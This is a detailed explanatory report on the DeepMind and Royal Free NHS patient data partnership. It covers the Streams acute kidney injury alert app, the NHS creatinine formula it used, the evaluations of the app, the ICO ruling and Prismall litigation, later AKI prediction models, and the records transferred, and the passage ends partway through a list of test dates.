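# The DeepMind and Royal Free patient data partnership and its transfer to Google

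## The organisations, the illness and the rules on patient records

In autumn 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust ("the Trust"), which runs three public hospitals in north London, began sending identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an artificial intelligence (AI) company that Google had bought the year before. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app that warns hospital staff when a patient's test results suggest acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function. Neither organisation told the patients. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, ruled that the Trust had broken the law by letting DeepMind use the records to test the app. The regulator asked the Trust to sign an undertaking, a commitment to make specified changes, but did not fine it. In 2018 and 2019 the app, its team and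 its hospital contracts moved from DeepMind to Google itself, which critics called a broken promise. A patient, Andrew Prismall, sued both companies for damages on behalf of about 1.6 million people. He lost in the High Court in 2023 and in the Court of Appeal in 2024.

Some accounts of the case wrongly date the transfer to 2016, the year the public learned of it. The records moved in late 2015, though sources differ on the month. Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, put the start of the flow at 18 November, and the ICO also used a November date. The High Court, in *Prismall v Google UK* (2023), put it in October, on the evidence of Cían Hughes, a doctor who played a central part in developing the app. The two dates may mark different events. The law blog Inside Privacy, in *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection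 Law*, gave 18 November as the day DeepMind began processing records for safety testing, which could have been some weeks after the records arrived.

The other error is to call Streams an AI product. It ran a fixed NHS formula that compares a patient's results over time for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Hughes told the court that the formula involves no AI of any kind. The confusion is understandable because AI was DeepMind's whole business, and on 27 October 2015 the company applied to an NHS research ethics committee for a study that would use machine learning to predict AKI better than the NHS formula did. The committee approved it two weeks later. Google and DeepMind told the court that they never carried out that work and never used the Trust's records for anything but Streams. Prismall's lawyers could not contradict this, though they pointed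 out how little the companies had disclosed about when and why they dropped the wider plan. The case ended before the companies' account could be tested at trial.

The chronology below draws on Powles and Hodson for the early events, on the High Court for most of the later ones, and on Panopticon's *Prismall in the Court of Appeal* (2024) for the appeal.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Clinicians at the Trust approach DeepMind about new software |
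| 29 September 2015 | The Trust and Google UK Limited sign an information sharing agreement (the "2015 agreement") |
| October or November 2015 | A live feed and a one-off copy of older records begin to reach DeepMind |
| December 2015 | Clinicians start testing Streams on real patients' data |
| 28 January 2016 | The Trust and DeepMind sign a memorandum on wider collaboration |
| 24 February 2016 | DeepMind announces Streams without mentioning the scale of the data |
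| 29 April 2016 | *New Scientist* magazine reveals the scale |
| 30 August 2016 | Streams joins the official register of medical devices |
| 10 November 2016 | The Trust and DeepMind sign new agreements (the "2016 agreements") that replace the one of 2015 |
| February 2017 | Streams goes into live use |
| 3 July 2017 | The ICO rules against the Trust |
| 2018 and 2019 | The app, its team and its contracts pass to Google |
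| About November 2019 | The Trust stops using Streams to detect AKI; by the end of January 2023 it has dropped the app |
| 28 April 2022 | Prismall issues his claim |
| 19 May 2023 | The High Court strikes the claim out |
| 11 December 2024 | The Court of Appeal dismisses his appeal |

### The Trust, DeepMind and Google

The National Health Service (NHS) uses tax money to treat patients free of charge. Most of its hospitals belong to trusts, public bodies that run one or more sites and hold the records of everyone they treat. The Trust's oldest site is the Royal Free Hospital, in Hampstead. Barnet Hospital and Chase Farm Hospital, in Enfield, joined the Trust in 2014.

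DeepMind started in London in 2010 and became known for programs that learn to play games. It had no experience of providing healthcare. Google bought it in 2014. The next year Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, and DeepMind became a subsidiary of Alphabet alongside Google. The signatory to the 2015 agreement was Google UK Limited, another company in the group, rather than DeepMind or Alphabet.

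Powles and Hodson complained in 2017 that neither side had ever adequately explained why a hospital would ask an AI company for an app that mostly displays test results. Hughes's evidence to the High Court later supplied part of an answer. Hughes had worked at University College London (UCL) on an earlier system for spotting AKI sooner. After that project closed in 2015, the Trust and UCL took the idea to DeepMind. This explains how the two sides met, but not why the Trust preferred a newcomer to a firm with a record in hospital software.

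### Acute kidney injury

Acute kidney injury (AKI) is a sudden fall in kidney function that may last hours or days. The "injury" in its name does not mean a blow or wound. The UK Renal Registry's *Summary of Acute Kidney Injury (AKI) Report* describes it as a frequent complication of other acute illness, such as sepsis or a heart attack. Doctors grade it from stage 1, the mildest, to stage 3. Patients with severe AKI may need dialysis, and many die.

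It affects up to one in five hospital patients worldwide, according to GIRFT (Getting It Right First Time), an NHS improvement programme. In England, more than half a million people had at least one episode in 2022, according to the UK Kidney Association (2024), and 68.6% of cases began outside hospital. The UK Renal Registry (2020) put the yearly cost to the NHS at between £434 million and £620 million, more than the cost of breast, lung and skin cancer combined.

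The figures for deaths vary with what people count. When Streams began, the usual figure was 40,000 excess deaths a year in England, from research reported in MDDUS's *Excess deaths with AKI could exceed 40,000 in England*. In its ethics application, DeepMind cited up to 100,000 hospital deaths a year "associated with" AKI and said that the right care could prevent up to 30% of them. Donal O'Donoghue, a kidney specialist who worked on the 40,000 estimate, blamed poor care for at least a thousand hospital deaths a month. The 100,000 may well include patients who died of sepsis with failing kidneys, regardless of how much their kidneys contributed. A warning system could help prevent only the preventable deaths, roughly 12,000 to 30,000 a year on these estimates, and only if good treatment follows the warning.

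Doctors miss AKI partly because it has few early symptoms and is masked by the illness that brought the patient to hospital. The main sign is a rise in creatinine, and a single result is hard to interpret without earlier ones. Most patients with AKI are also on wards without kidney specialists. In 2009 a national enquiry reported on the problem, after expert reviewers had examined the care of patients who died with AKI. According to NHS England's summary (2014), the reviewers judged only half of the care good. Among patients who developed AKI after admission, they found an unacceptable delay in recognising it in 43% and thought the condition avoidable in 21%. Because the enquiry looked only at deaths, it probably makes ordinary care look worse than it was. It still pushed the NHS to act, and in June 2014 NHS England recommended that hospitals adopt an automatic alert based on the formula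 that Streams later used. Such an alert can shorten the delay in recognition, but only for patients who have had a blood test.

### Two bodies of law

A hospital had to satisfy two sets of rules on patient records. One was the Data Protection Act 1998, which covered all personal data and applied until May 2018. Its eight principles, as listed in the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), required among other things that information be "fairly and lawfully processed", relevant and not excessive, and secure. Health records counted as sensitive, so an organisation also needed a specific ground for using them. Powles and Hodson identify two that DeepMind could have relied on. The first was the patient's explicit consent. The second required that the use be necessary for "medical purposes" and that the user be a health professional or owe an equivalent duty of confidentiality. The Act defined medical purposes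 broadly, to include research and the management of health services as well as treatment.

The duty of confidentiality comes from court decisions. Someone who receives information in confidence, as a doctor does, may not disclose it without a lawful reason, such as the patient's consent, a statute or an overriding public interest. The duty is stricter than the Act on research and planning, because a project's usefulness does not by itself release a doctor from it. The Act also required processing to be lawful, so a hospital that breached confidence breached the Act as well. The ICO used this reasoning in its finding against the Trust.

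Most of the later argument depends on four terms. A *data controller* decides why and how to use personal data and bears the main legal duties. A hospital is the controller of its patients' X-rays if it chooses to keep them all on a central system and decides who may open them. A *data processor* handles data only on the controller's instructions, such as a printing firm that posts a hospital's appointment letters from a list it may not use for anything else.

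Whether a company is legally a processor depends on what it actually does, even if a contract calls it one. Powles and Hodson cite an example from the ICO's guidance, in which a car rental company hires a tracking firm to help recover its cars. The tracking firm uses its own secret know-how to decide which data to collect and how to analyse them, so it is more than a processor. They thought DeepMind was arguably in the same position. The Commissioner disagreed and treated DeepMind as a processor in a letter to the Trust, which A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* quotes. Her ruling was therefore against the Trust.

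*Direct care* is activity that prevents, investigates or treats illness in an identified individual. It includes a nurse checking a patient's potassium level before giving a drug, but not a manager counting last winter's hip fractures to plan beds, even if future patients benefit. *Implied consent* is agreement inferred from a patient's conduct. For example, a surgeon who hands a patient over to a post-operative nurse also passes on the notes without asking permission, because the patient plainly expects it.

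The NHS accepts implied consent for sharing records within direct care. For other uses of identifiable records, it generally needs explicit consent or a special legal approval. The limits of direct care were less clear, and the National Data Guardian (2017) reported that professionals were unsure how far implied consent extended. Her office was exploring whether patients' *reasonable expectations* of how their information would be used could help to set the limit. The Trust's legal position depended on a broad reading of direct care. It held that keeping everyone's records ready for Streams was direct care, so implied consent covered all of them.

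### Who oversees patient data

The ICO enforces data protection law. In 2017 it could prosecute, audit, issue enforcement notices and fine a controller up to £500,000. An undertaking is a commitment that an organisation gives to the ICO, not one of the ICO's statutory powers.

The National Data Guardian (NDG) advises and challenges the health system on confidential patient information. Dame Fiona Caldicott became the first holder of the post in November 2014. The post did not yet have a statutory basis, and she had no power to impose fines or prohibitions. She wrote letters and advised regulators that asked for her opinion, as the ICO did in this case. In June 2016 she wrote to the Trust to ask whether the amount of data was proportionate to the project and whether the app met the standards for medical devices (Caldicott, 2016).

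The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) sets those standards, and its remit includes software such as Streams. The Health Research Authority (HRA) sets the framework for health research. Its Confidentiality Advisory Group considers requests to use identifiable records where asking every patient for consent would be impractical. Approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 lifts the duty of confidentiality for that use.

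According to Powles and Hodson, the Trust and DeepMind did not approach the ICO, the HRA or the MHRA about the transfer beforehand. The ethics committee's approval of November 2015 was for the machine-learning study. The only outside check came in December 2015, when NHS Digital, the national body for health data, reviewed a self-assessment form on computer security. DeepMind already had the records by then. Live tests of Streams began that month without the registration that the MHRA required, and DeepMind stopped using the app for several months from July 2016 until it had registered it.

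### The failure of care.data

The Trust and DeepMind kept quiet at a very bad time. In 2013 the NHS in England had begun preparing care.data, a scheme to copy records every month from general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) into a central database for planning and research. An Act of 2012 obliged practices to hand the data over. Patients could opt out, but *The care.data consensus* records that the leaflet NHS England sent to 22 million homes, at a cost of £1 million, did not contain the scheme's name or an opt-out form. *Media content analysis of general practitioners' reactions to care.data* (Ford, Kazempour and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 1,400 people in which 23% remembered getting the leaflet and 45% did not understand the scheme. Of 600 GPs, 80% felt that they did not know enough about it.

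GPs were also subject to both bodies of law. Statute required them to send the records, but the duty of confidentiality seemed to forbid it unless their patients understood what was happening. Some GPs opted out all their patients and accepted that this broke their contracts.

In February 2014 NHS England (2014) postponed the start from April to the autumn, conceding that patients needed more time to learn about the scheme and their right to object. The collection never started nationally. NHS England closed the programme in July 2016, on the day that Caldicott's *Review of data security, consent and opt-outs* (2016) proposed a new opt-out. NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices* (2016) shows that by that October 2.2% of more than 57 million patients, or over 1.2 million people, had refused to let identifying information leave NHS Digital for purposes beyond direct care.

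Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods argued in *The social licence for research* (2015) that care.data had legal authority but lacked a "social licence", meaning that it fell short of what society expects beyond compliance with the rules. The Streams project had a purpose much closer to patients' own treatment, which should have made it easier to defend. But care.data at least had a statute, a leaflet and an opt-out, and the Trust offered its patients none of these. The Health Secretary commissioned Caldicott's review of consent and opt-outs in September 2015, the same month the Trust signed its agreement with Google. Powles and Hodson had care.data in mind when they called the failure to hold any conversation with patients "inexcusable".

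## How Streams detected kidney injury and what it changed in the hospital

The Trust argued that it was justified in sending the records because Streams was part of patients' care. The strength of that argument depends partly on what the app did with a record and whether patients did better because of it.

### From a blood sample to a warning

Suppose a patient arrives at the Royal Free Hospital's emergency department with a chest infection. A nurse takes blood, and the laboratory measures its creatinine. Most healthy adults have between 50 and 110 micromoles per litre (µmol/L). The number alone is a poor guide because muscular people naturally have more creatinine than frail ones, so a doctor needs to know how far it has risen above the patient's usual level.

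Hospitals used to make this comparison in their own ways, if at all. NHS England (2014) objected that one hospital's system could miss a patient another's would catch. In June 2013 clinical biochemists, kidney specialists and suppliers of laboratory software met to agree a common formula, derived from KDIGO, an international classification of kidney disease. NHS England's *Standardising the early identification of Acute Kidney Injury* (2014), a directive of 9 June 2014, required acute hospital trusts to install the formula in their laboratory software within nine months.

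The formula compares each new creatinine result, C, with two reference values, which Johnson, Hounkpatin and colleagues (2017), in *Using a linked database for epidemiology across the primary and secondary care*, define as follows:

- R1 is the lowest result from the previous 7 days.
- R2 is the median (the middle value in order of size) of the results from 8 to 365 days earlier.

The software divides C by each reference value and keeps the larger ratio, r:

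r = max(C / R1, C / R2)

If only one reference value exists, the software uses that one. It then assigns a stage.

| Larger ratio (r) | Further condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | None | Stage 3 |
| 1.5 or more | Creatinine is now above 354 µmol/L | Stage 3 |
| 2 to just under 3 | None | Stage 2 |
| 1.5 to just under 2 | None | Stage 1 |
| Under 1.5 | Creatinine has risen by more than 26 µmol/L within 48 hours | Stage 1 |
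| Under 1.5 | No such rise | No warning |

Suppose the patient with the chest infection is a woman whose results from the past year are 70, 74 and 80, with none from the past week. Her median is 74. Today's result is 152, which is 2.05 times the median, so the formula gives stage 2.

A man on a surgical ward has a median creatinine of 100 µmol/L for the past year. His creatinine was 102 yesterday and is 131 today. The ratios are 131 / 100 = 1.31 and 131 / 102 = 1.28, both too low for a warning. But his creatinine has risen by 29 µmol/L in a day, which is above the threshold of 26, so he gets a stage 1 warning.

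The formula works poorly without a good reference value. A man whose creatinine is normally 85 might arrive with a result of 240 after two years without a blood test. That is 2.8 times his usual level and ought to count as stage 2, but the software has nothing to compare it with and gives no stage. Under the UK Renal Registry's *Acute Kidney Injury Warning Algorithm Best Practice Guidance* (2014), the laboratory should attach a comment that the creatinine is high and that the doctor should consider an early repeat. If the repeat next day is 255, the software compares it with 240 and finds a ratio of only 1.06 and a rise of only 15. It gives no warning, although the man's creatinine is three times his normal level.

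False alarms also happen. If a nurse takes blood from an arm with a drip in it, the fluid dilutes the sample, and a true creatinine of 90 might come out as 45. The next accurate result of 90 then looks like a doubling and sets off a stage 2 warning for a patient with healthy kidneys. The UK Renal Registry lists this as a known cause of false alarms, which it says can also occur in dialysis patients on ordinary wards and people with stable chronic kidney disease. If someone's creatinine is always around 300, a rise to 330 may be normal variation but still exceeds the 26 µmol/L limit.

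Sources interpret the rule on reference values differently. *Severe acute kidney disease is associated with worse kidney outcome* uses the median only for patients who have no result from the past week. The difference matters for patients who are already ill when they arrive. If a patient's median is 80, and she had 170 yesterday and 180 today, the NHS formula compares 180 with 80 and gives stage 2. Under the paper's interpretation, it compares 180 with 170 and gives no stage. Guidance from the UK Renal Registry (2016) supports the stage 2 result, since it tells laboratories to calculate both comparisons and check the higher one against 1.5.

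### How many cases the formula misses

*Acute kidney injury* (Sawhney, Fluck and colleagues, 2015) tested the formula on 2003 blood results from the Grampian region of Scotland. Among patients with reduced kidney function, hospital doctors had recorded AKI as a diagnosis for 329, and the formula picked out 300 of them (91.2%). Adding three more rules raised this to 96.7%, but also increased the number of patients with a warning from 4,373 to 7,106. One of the extra rules relied on blood tests from the following month, so no hospital could use it in real time.

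This is a respectable result for a formula a doctor could work out on paper, but it covers only missed cases. Hospitals in 2003 recorded AKI in fewer than half of the patients who had it, so the researchers could not tell how many of the other warnings were false and did not try to estimate the number.

Reference values are often missing. In Grampian, 92.1% of tests on people with reduced kidney function had an earlier result within a year, but only 68.5% of tests on people with normal function did. Johnson and colleagues applied the formula to 642,337 adults in Hampshire and found that 27.4% had two or more results on file, the minimum for a warning. The people without them were mostly younger and presumably healthier. A hospital would also find a sudden high result hardest to interpret in these people.

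The other main weakness is delay, which more data would not fix. Creatinine builds up in the blood only after the kidneys have begun to fail, so it can lag behind the damage by hours or even days. Even if the hospital delivers the warning immediately, the kidneys have already been damaged.

For an adult, the formula needs only dated creatinine results from the past year and something to identify the patient. The Trust sent DeepMind much more than that, and the justification for sending the rest depends on the app's other functions.

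### What Streams added

The 2014 directive dealt only with detection. The laboratory software attaches a stage of 1, 2 or 3 to the blood result, and each hospital decides how to report it to a doctor. At a minimum, the stage appears on the screen where staff look up test results, so they see it only if they log in and look. NHS England had no plans to buy software for this second step. Streams was an attempt to provide it.

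Before Streams, doctors at the Royal Free Hospital checked results on desktop computers, usually in batches at the end of the working day. Laboratory staff telephoned the ward if a result suggested acute kidney injury, and ward doctors contacted kidney specialists by pager. *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019) describes this system and what replaced it.

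Under the new arrangement, the hospital's computers sent each creatinine result to Streams as it came in, and Streams immediately applied the NHS formula. Filters excluded children's results. If the formula gave a stage of kidney injury, the app sent an alert to the iPhones of the kidney specialists on duty. A team of nurses who look after deteriorating patients received alerts only for stages 2 and 3.

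The specialist could then open the patient's record on the phone. According to *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 2)* (Connell, Black and colleagues, 2019), the app used more than blood results here. It showed a graph of creatinine over time, flags for life-threatening complications such as high potassium, earlier episodes of AKI, personal details, and past diagnoses from the hospital's coded records. A creatinine of 180 means something different in a patient with long-standing kidney disease than in someone who was healthy last month, and a specialist who can see the history can often tell the two apart without walking to the ward.

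The hospital asked its specialists to review each alert within two hours. If the patient needed attention, the specialists followed a set protocol, filed a copy in the notes and added a sticker with instructions for the nurses. Streams sent a second alert if the patient had not recovered after 48 hours, or sooner if the kidney injury moved to a worse stage. The hospital did not hire extra staff for this work.

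Forty-seven doctors and nurses shared six phones during the 18-week main trial, from 8 May to 10 September 2017. The formula produced 2,254 alerts in that period, about 18 a day. Two doctors who checked them afterwards confirmed 919 episodes of AKI. The rest must have included both false alarms and repeat alerts about the same patient, so the figures do not give a false-alarm rate.

### What the evaluations found

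In an earlier randomised trial elsewhere, automatic text messages about AKI had made no difference to patients' treatment or outcomes. Connell and colleagues thought this might be because nobody had changed what staff did when they received a message. At the Royal Free, they therefore tested the app together with the specialist team and the protocol. This made success more likely, but it also meant they could not separate the effect of the software from that of having specialists follow a checklist.

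The first paper covers patients who already had AKI when they reached the emergency department. *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* (Connell, Raine and colleagues, 2019) covers those who developed it later in their stay and adds a cost analysis. Both papers compare May 2016 to January 2017, before the pathway was in use, with May to September 2017. They also use the Trust's Barnet Hospital, which did not have Streams, as a comparison. If patients at Barnet improved as much as those at the Royal Free, something other than the app was probably responsible.

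The main outcome was whether a patient's creatinine had returned to within 120% of its reference level by discharge. The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no change. The brackets show the range of values that fit the data (the 95% confidence interval).

| | AKI on arrival | AKI later in the stay |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Free cases, before and after | 766 and 439 | 994 and 480 |
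| Barnet cases, before and after | 1,015 and 422 | 654 and 350 |
| Median time until a specialist saw the alert | 11.5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Change in recovery at the Royal Free | 1.03 (0.56 to 1.87) | 1.00 (0.58 to 1.71) |
| Change in deaths within 30 days at the Royal Free | 0.44 (0.19 to 1.01) | 1.18 (0.55 to 2.52) |

Recovery did not change immediately in either group when the pathway began. It then started to improve from week to week among the emergency patients, but this trend was not significantly different from Barnet's. Estimated deaths fell among emergency patients and rose in the other group, though both results are compatible with no effect. The fall was large and narrowly missed statistical significance, so a real benefit is possible, but the comparison with Barnet did not confirm it and the researchers did not claim it.

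The clearest gain was in recognising AKI. Trainee doctors from outside the project reviewed the notes of 508 emergency patients with confirmed AKI. Staff had failed to record the condition in 33 of 266 cases (12.4%) before the pathway was introduced and in 8 of 242 (3.3%) afterwards. They also recognised it sooner. They stopped or adjusted drugs that can harm the kidneys after a median of 145 minutes instead of 207.5, although this difference is based on only 71 patients and is barely significant. Treatment for infection and urinary tract blockages was also slightly faster, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

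Even the gain in recognition is probably overstated. The reviewers counted AKI as recognised when someone had written it in the notes, and the new pathway required the specialists to put a form in the notes, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. There were no equivalent figures from Barnet to show what would have happened anyway. The sample also contained equal numbers of stage 1, 2 and 3 cases, whereas most real cases are stage 1, so 12.4% is not the share of all AKI that the department used to miss. Still, the unrecognised share fell by almost three quarters, which is too much for these problems to fully explain, so it seems likely that fewer patients went unnoticed.

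The best-known result is Connell and colleagues' estimate that the average cost of an admission with AKI fell by £2,123 more at the Royal Free than at Barnet, with a confidence interval of £222 to £4,024. They compared the same months in 2016 and 2017, so seasonal differences do not explain the result. When they used the longer period before Streams was introduced, the estimated saving was £1,631. Neither figure includes the cost of the technology, and they estimated that Streams would save money only if it cost less than about £1,600 per admission.

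The source of the saving is unclear. The researchers thought shorter stays and less time in the operating theatre contributed most, but no single component changed significantly, and their separate analysis found that stays had become longer at both hospitals. Patients also recovered no better, though better recovery would have been the natural reason for lower costs. A few very expensive patients can shift an average like this one. At the Royal Free, one admission in a hundred cost over £90,000, while half cost less than about £5,700. The result justified a larger study but was weak evidence that Streams saved the NHS money.

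The odds of a cardiac arrest fell by 45% across the whole Royal Free Hospital, but the rate also fell at Barnet, and the difference between the two hospitals' changes was not significant. Staff told the researchers that early contact with specialists had prompted more conversations about whether to resuscitate a patient. The hospital did not count arrests in patients with a "not for resuscitation" order, so more of these orders would lower the figure even if the same number of patients' hearts stopped.

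Faster recognition did not lead to better recovery, perhaps because the damage was already done by the time creatinine rose, especially in people who fell ill at home. The Royal Free's results were also better than average before the pathway, when 15.0% of its emergency patients with AKI died within 30 days, compared with 18.1% of AKI patients nationally. Barnet was running its own projects on sepsis and deteriorating patients, which may have hidden a benefit, and 18 weeks at one hospital was too short to detect a modest effect. On the other hand, the "after" period ran only from May to September, when fewer people with AKI die than in winter, which should have made the app look more effective. Patients may still have benefited, but the evidence gives little reason to assume so.

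People with an interest in the outcome wrote the evaluations. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Cían Hughes, whose evidence the High Court later relied on, were co-authors of both papers. Three of the academic and hospital authors, Geraint Rees, Hugh Montgomery and Christopher Laing, were paid contractors of DeepMind by July 2019. Laing was also one of the two doctors who decided which alerts were genuine. As safeguards, the researchers published their plan in advance, UCL carried out the analysis, and an independent committee that included a patient reviewed it. The researchers also reported plainly that their main measure had not changed, a result they might have played down if they were trying to promote a product.

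UCL's research office classed the work as service evaluation rather than research, so the team did not ask patients for consent. The papers appeared in July 2019, and the Trust stopped using Streams to detect AKI about four months later. By then, nobody had carried out the larger study of the pathway across several hospitals that the researchers had recommended.

### Whether Streams was AI

Streams followed fixed rules, including those for filters and repeat alerts, and did not learn from the patient data it processed. A group of specialists had chosen the ratios of 1.5, 2 and 3 before DeepMind was involved. Johnson and colleagues rebuilt the formula as ordinary database queries.

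DeepMind's staff did not describe Streams as AI in 2019. In their evaluation with Connell and colleagues, they presented machine learning as a possible next step that "may enable AKI prediction ahead of time". Some people use "AI" for any software that automates an expert's judgement. That definition would include Streams, but it would also include the laboratory system of every English hospital that installed the formula, and few would call those systems AI.

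Streams used no machine learning, so fears that DeepMind was training an AI system through the app were mistaken. For the same reason, the company could not cite the needs of machine learning to justify the scale of the data.

The timing of DeepMind's publications made it easier to mistake Streams for a machine learning tool. On 31 July 2019, the day the emergency evaluation came out, the company also published a model that did apply machine learning to AKI. The ethics committee had approved this kind of research in November 2015, but the model was built from the records of patients in another country, not the Trust's.

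### The model built on American veterans' records

DeepMind's partner was the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large public hospital system for former members of the armed forces. The VA supplied the records of 703,782 adults, with their identities removed. DeepMind used them to train a neural network, a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers until its output matches past cases. The network worked through each patient's history in six-hour blocks, and after each block it estimated the chance that AKI would begin within the next 48 hours. This was a much more ambitious aim than that of the NHS formula, which can only detect a rise in creatinine that has already occurred.

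The model predicted 55.8% of all AKI episodes among hospital patients, and 90.2% of those severe enough that the patient later needed dialysis. It gave up to 48 hours' notice, not "more than 48 hours" as Fortune (2019) reported. There were two false alerts for every true one. About half of the false alerts were for patients who did have AKI at some point in the same admission, which means that many identified the right patient at the wrong time.

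A common score for such models is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who goes on to develop the condition than to one who does not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The review *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better* gives the veterans' model 0.921 at 48 hours, which is high. But very few patients are about to develop AKI at any given moment, so even a model with a high score and a small error rate among the other patients can produce more false alerts than true ones. The reviewers also cautioned that the score came from a large and heavily processed dataset.

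Most veterans are men. Women made up only 6.38% of the patients, and DeepMind and the VA acknowledged that the model did less well for them, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*. In July 2019 Dominic King, DeepMind Health's clinical lead, told Fortune that the company was talking to regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration, about the approvals it would need to sell this kind of technology. At that point nobody outside the project had tested the model on other patients.

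Researchers at the University of Michigan later built their own version of DeepMind's model for predicting acute kidney injury, because DeepMind had not released its code. They trained it on the records of more than 700,000 veterans and tested it both on veterans and on patients at a large teaching hospital. It worked, and the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* quotes praise for it as "a phenomenal model". But it was less accurate for women in both groups, and Fierce Biotech reports that training it on more women might not be enough to fix this. This suggests that a hospital has to check whether a model suits its patients, even if the training records included people like them.

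We cannot tell from this how the model would have performed at the Royal Free. About 45% of the AKI patients in the evaluations there were women. In Hampshire, Johnson and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of patients' first alerts were for AKI that had begun outside hospital, which a model that monitors hospital patients cannot predict.

### AKI prediction in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since produced many more models, and some are in commercial products. Epic, a big American supplier of hospital record systems, offers one that estimates the risk of AKI during a hospital stay. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, trained it on its own patients and tested it on nearly 40,000 stays between August 2022 and January 2023. The model had moderate success, but it was more reliable for patients at low risk than for those at high risk, which limits its use as a warning system.

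*Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative recent test. It compared three neural networks with two simpler models, using 157,323 admissions from two South Korean hospitals and an American intensive care database. AITRICS, a company in Seoul, employed at least one author.

At the hospital where the researchers built the models, the best network scored an AUROC of 0.961 when AKI began and 0.944 when predicting it 72 hours ahead. At the other Korean hospital, the same network scored 0.818 and 0.759. The networks' added complexity helped less for longer-range predictions and at the second hospital, where both simpler models beat all three networks at 72 hours.

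Lee and colleagues then tested the models as a hospital would use them, with a new prediction every 12 hours. Most earlier studies had tested only one prediction per patient, at a fixed time before the event. The network with the best headline score was useless in this setting because, at a standard threshold, it raised an alert for more than 98% of the patients who never developed AKI. The network that had ranked last of the three raised only 1.5 to 2.4 alerts for each true case. This lower rate is not comparable with the three alerts per true case from the veterans' model, because this version of the network had learned to identify AKI at its onset and not two days before.

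The study also left out anyone who developed AKI within 72 hours of the start of their records, because the models needed that much history. Many of the emergency patients at the Royal Free would have been in that group. Since the researchers used past records, no doctor acted on the predictions. They acknowledge that such a study cannot show how clinicians would respond to an alert or whether patients would benefit. In the evaluations of Streams, a much simpler tool, better detection did not measurably improve recovery.

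England still uses the fixed formula of 2014 as its national standard. The UK Renal Registry revised its guidance in January 2024 but did not replace the formula. *Distinguishing AKI from CKD* (2026) shows that doctors still struggle with patients who have a high creatinine and no earlier result. The deadline for installing the formula was in 2015. According to the UK Kidney Association, a national audit of almost 1,000 patients with stage 2 or 3 AKI in 2019 found little improvement in care or outcomes over the previous decade.

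The UK Kidney Association reports that the share of people who died within 30 days of their first alert fell from 18.8% in 2022 to 17.6% in 2023 and 16.6% in 2024. Better care may be part of the reason, but the death rate would also fall, without any change in treatment, if laboratories picked up more mild cases. Nearly 80% of episodes now start with a stage 1 alert, the mildest level.

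## Which records moved and what the contracts allowed

The Trust sent DeepMind the creatinine results that Streams needed to raise an alert and the medical history that specialists used to assess the alert. The contract under which it shared this data covered far more than kidney injury.

### What the Trust sent

For the earlier kidney project, the Trust had been sending data to UCL over a secure feed run by Carelink. According to Hughes, the Trust had Carelink switch the feed to DeepMind in October 2015. At about the same time, it sent DeepMind a one-off copy of older records. Williams (2023), the High Court judge in the damages claim *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor*, used Hughes's evidence to describe what the data contained.

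Most of the data came as messages in HL7, a standard format for exchanging health records. The hospital's computers generated a message each time something happened to a patient. DeepMind received only some types of message, along with a separate set of coded histories.

| Type of record | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Admission, discharge and transfer messages | When a patient arrived, left or moved within the Trust |
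| Order messages | Tests that a clinician had requested, such as an X-ray, and confirmation of the request |
| Result messages | Blood test and radiology results, sometimes with notes typed by staff |
| Hospital Episode Statistics | Codes for past diagnoses and procedures |

Any HL7 message could include the patient's name, date of birth, address, contact details, sex and ethnic origin, though many lacked some of these. The coded histories identified patients only by number, but this gave little protection because Streams had to match each history to a named patient to show it to a doctor.

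Suppose a woman went to the Royal Free Hospital in 2014 with a broken wrist and had never had her kidneys tested. DeepMind could still have received her name and address, the time she arrived, the order for an X-ray, the radiologist's report and the time she left.

DeepMind may have received data on people who had never been to one of the Trust's hospitals, because the Trust's laboratories also tested blood for local GPs and those results were included. There was good reason to include them, since an earlier GP test may be the only evidence of a patient's normal creatinine. There was less reason to include so much data from the Barnet and Chase Farm hospitals. The Royal Free's *Request for information* (2016), a letter of 1 July 2016 to the National Data Guardian, explained that Streams generated alerts only for patients at the Royal Free Hospital, so a Barnet patient's history would help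 only if that patient was later treated there.

The agreement covered five years of old records, and Powles and Hodson wrote that the data went back to 2010. Hughes told the court that the Trust sent four years at most, because much of the older material was poor quality or in the wrong format. The Royal Free Hospital supplied up to four years of blood tests and radiology reports, but Chase Farm supplied one year of laboratory results and almost nothing else.

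The figure of 1.6 million comes from the ICO's letters to the Trust. Google and DeepMind have not disputed it, but nobody has been able to calculate the exact number. By November 2016 the Trust's own estimate, given in its *Key Q&A for media*, was around 2 million records, though the Trust said many were incomplete histories and some were just one blood test.

The data travelled over an encrypted connection to servers in a London data centre. DeepMind used locked cages there, but the contract for the space was in the name of Google UK Limited, for what the Royal Free's letter called "group contractual reasons". According to Hughes, DeepMind's software converted the messages into a form Streams could display, without anyone at the company reading them. Once the app was in use, a few authorised staff looked at individual records when a clinician reported a fault, which Hughes recalled happening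 less than once a month, and at 10 to 15 patients' data each time they updated the app.

### Three short tests on real patients

DeepMind designed and wrote the app between July and November 2015 using made-up records, and then tested it on thousands of fictitious patients. Only the last stage of testing involved real ones. The Royal Free's letter gives three periods:

- 14 to 16 December 2015
- 6 to 12 February 2016
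- 9 to 11 May 2016

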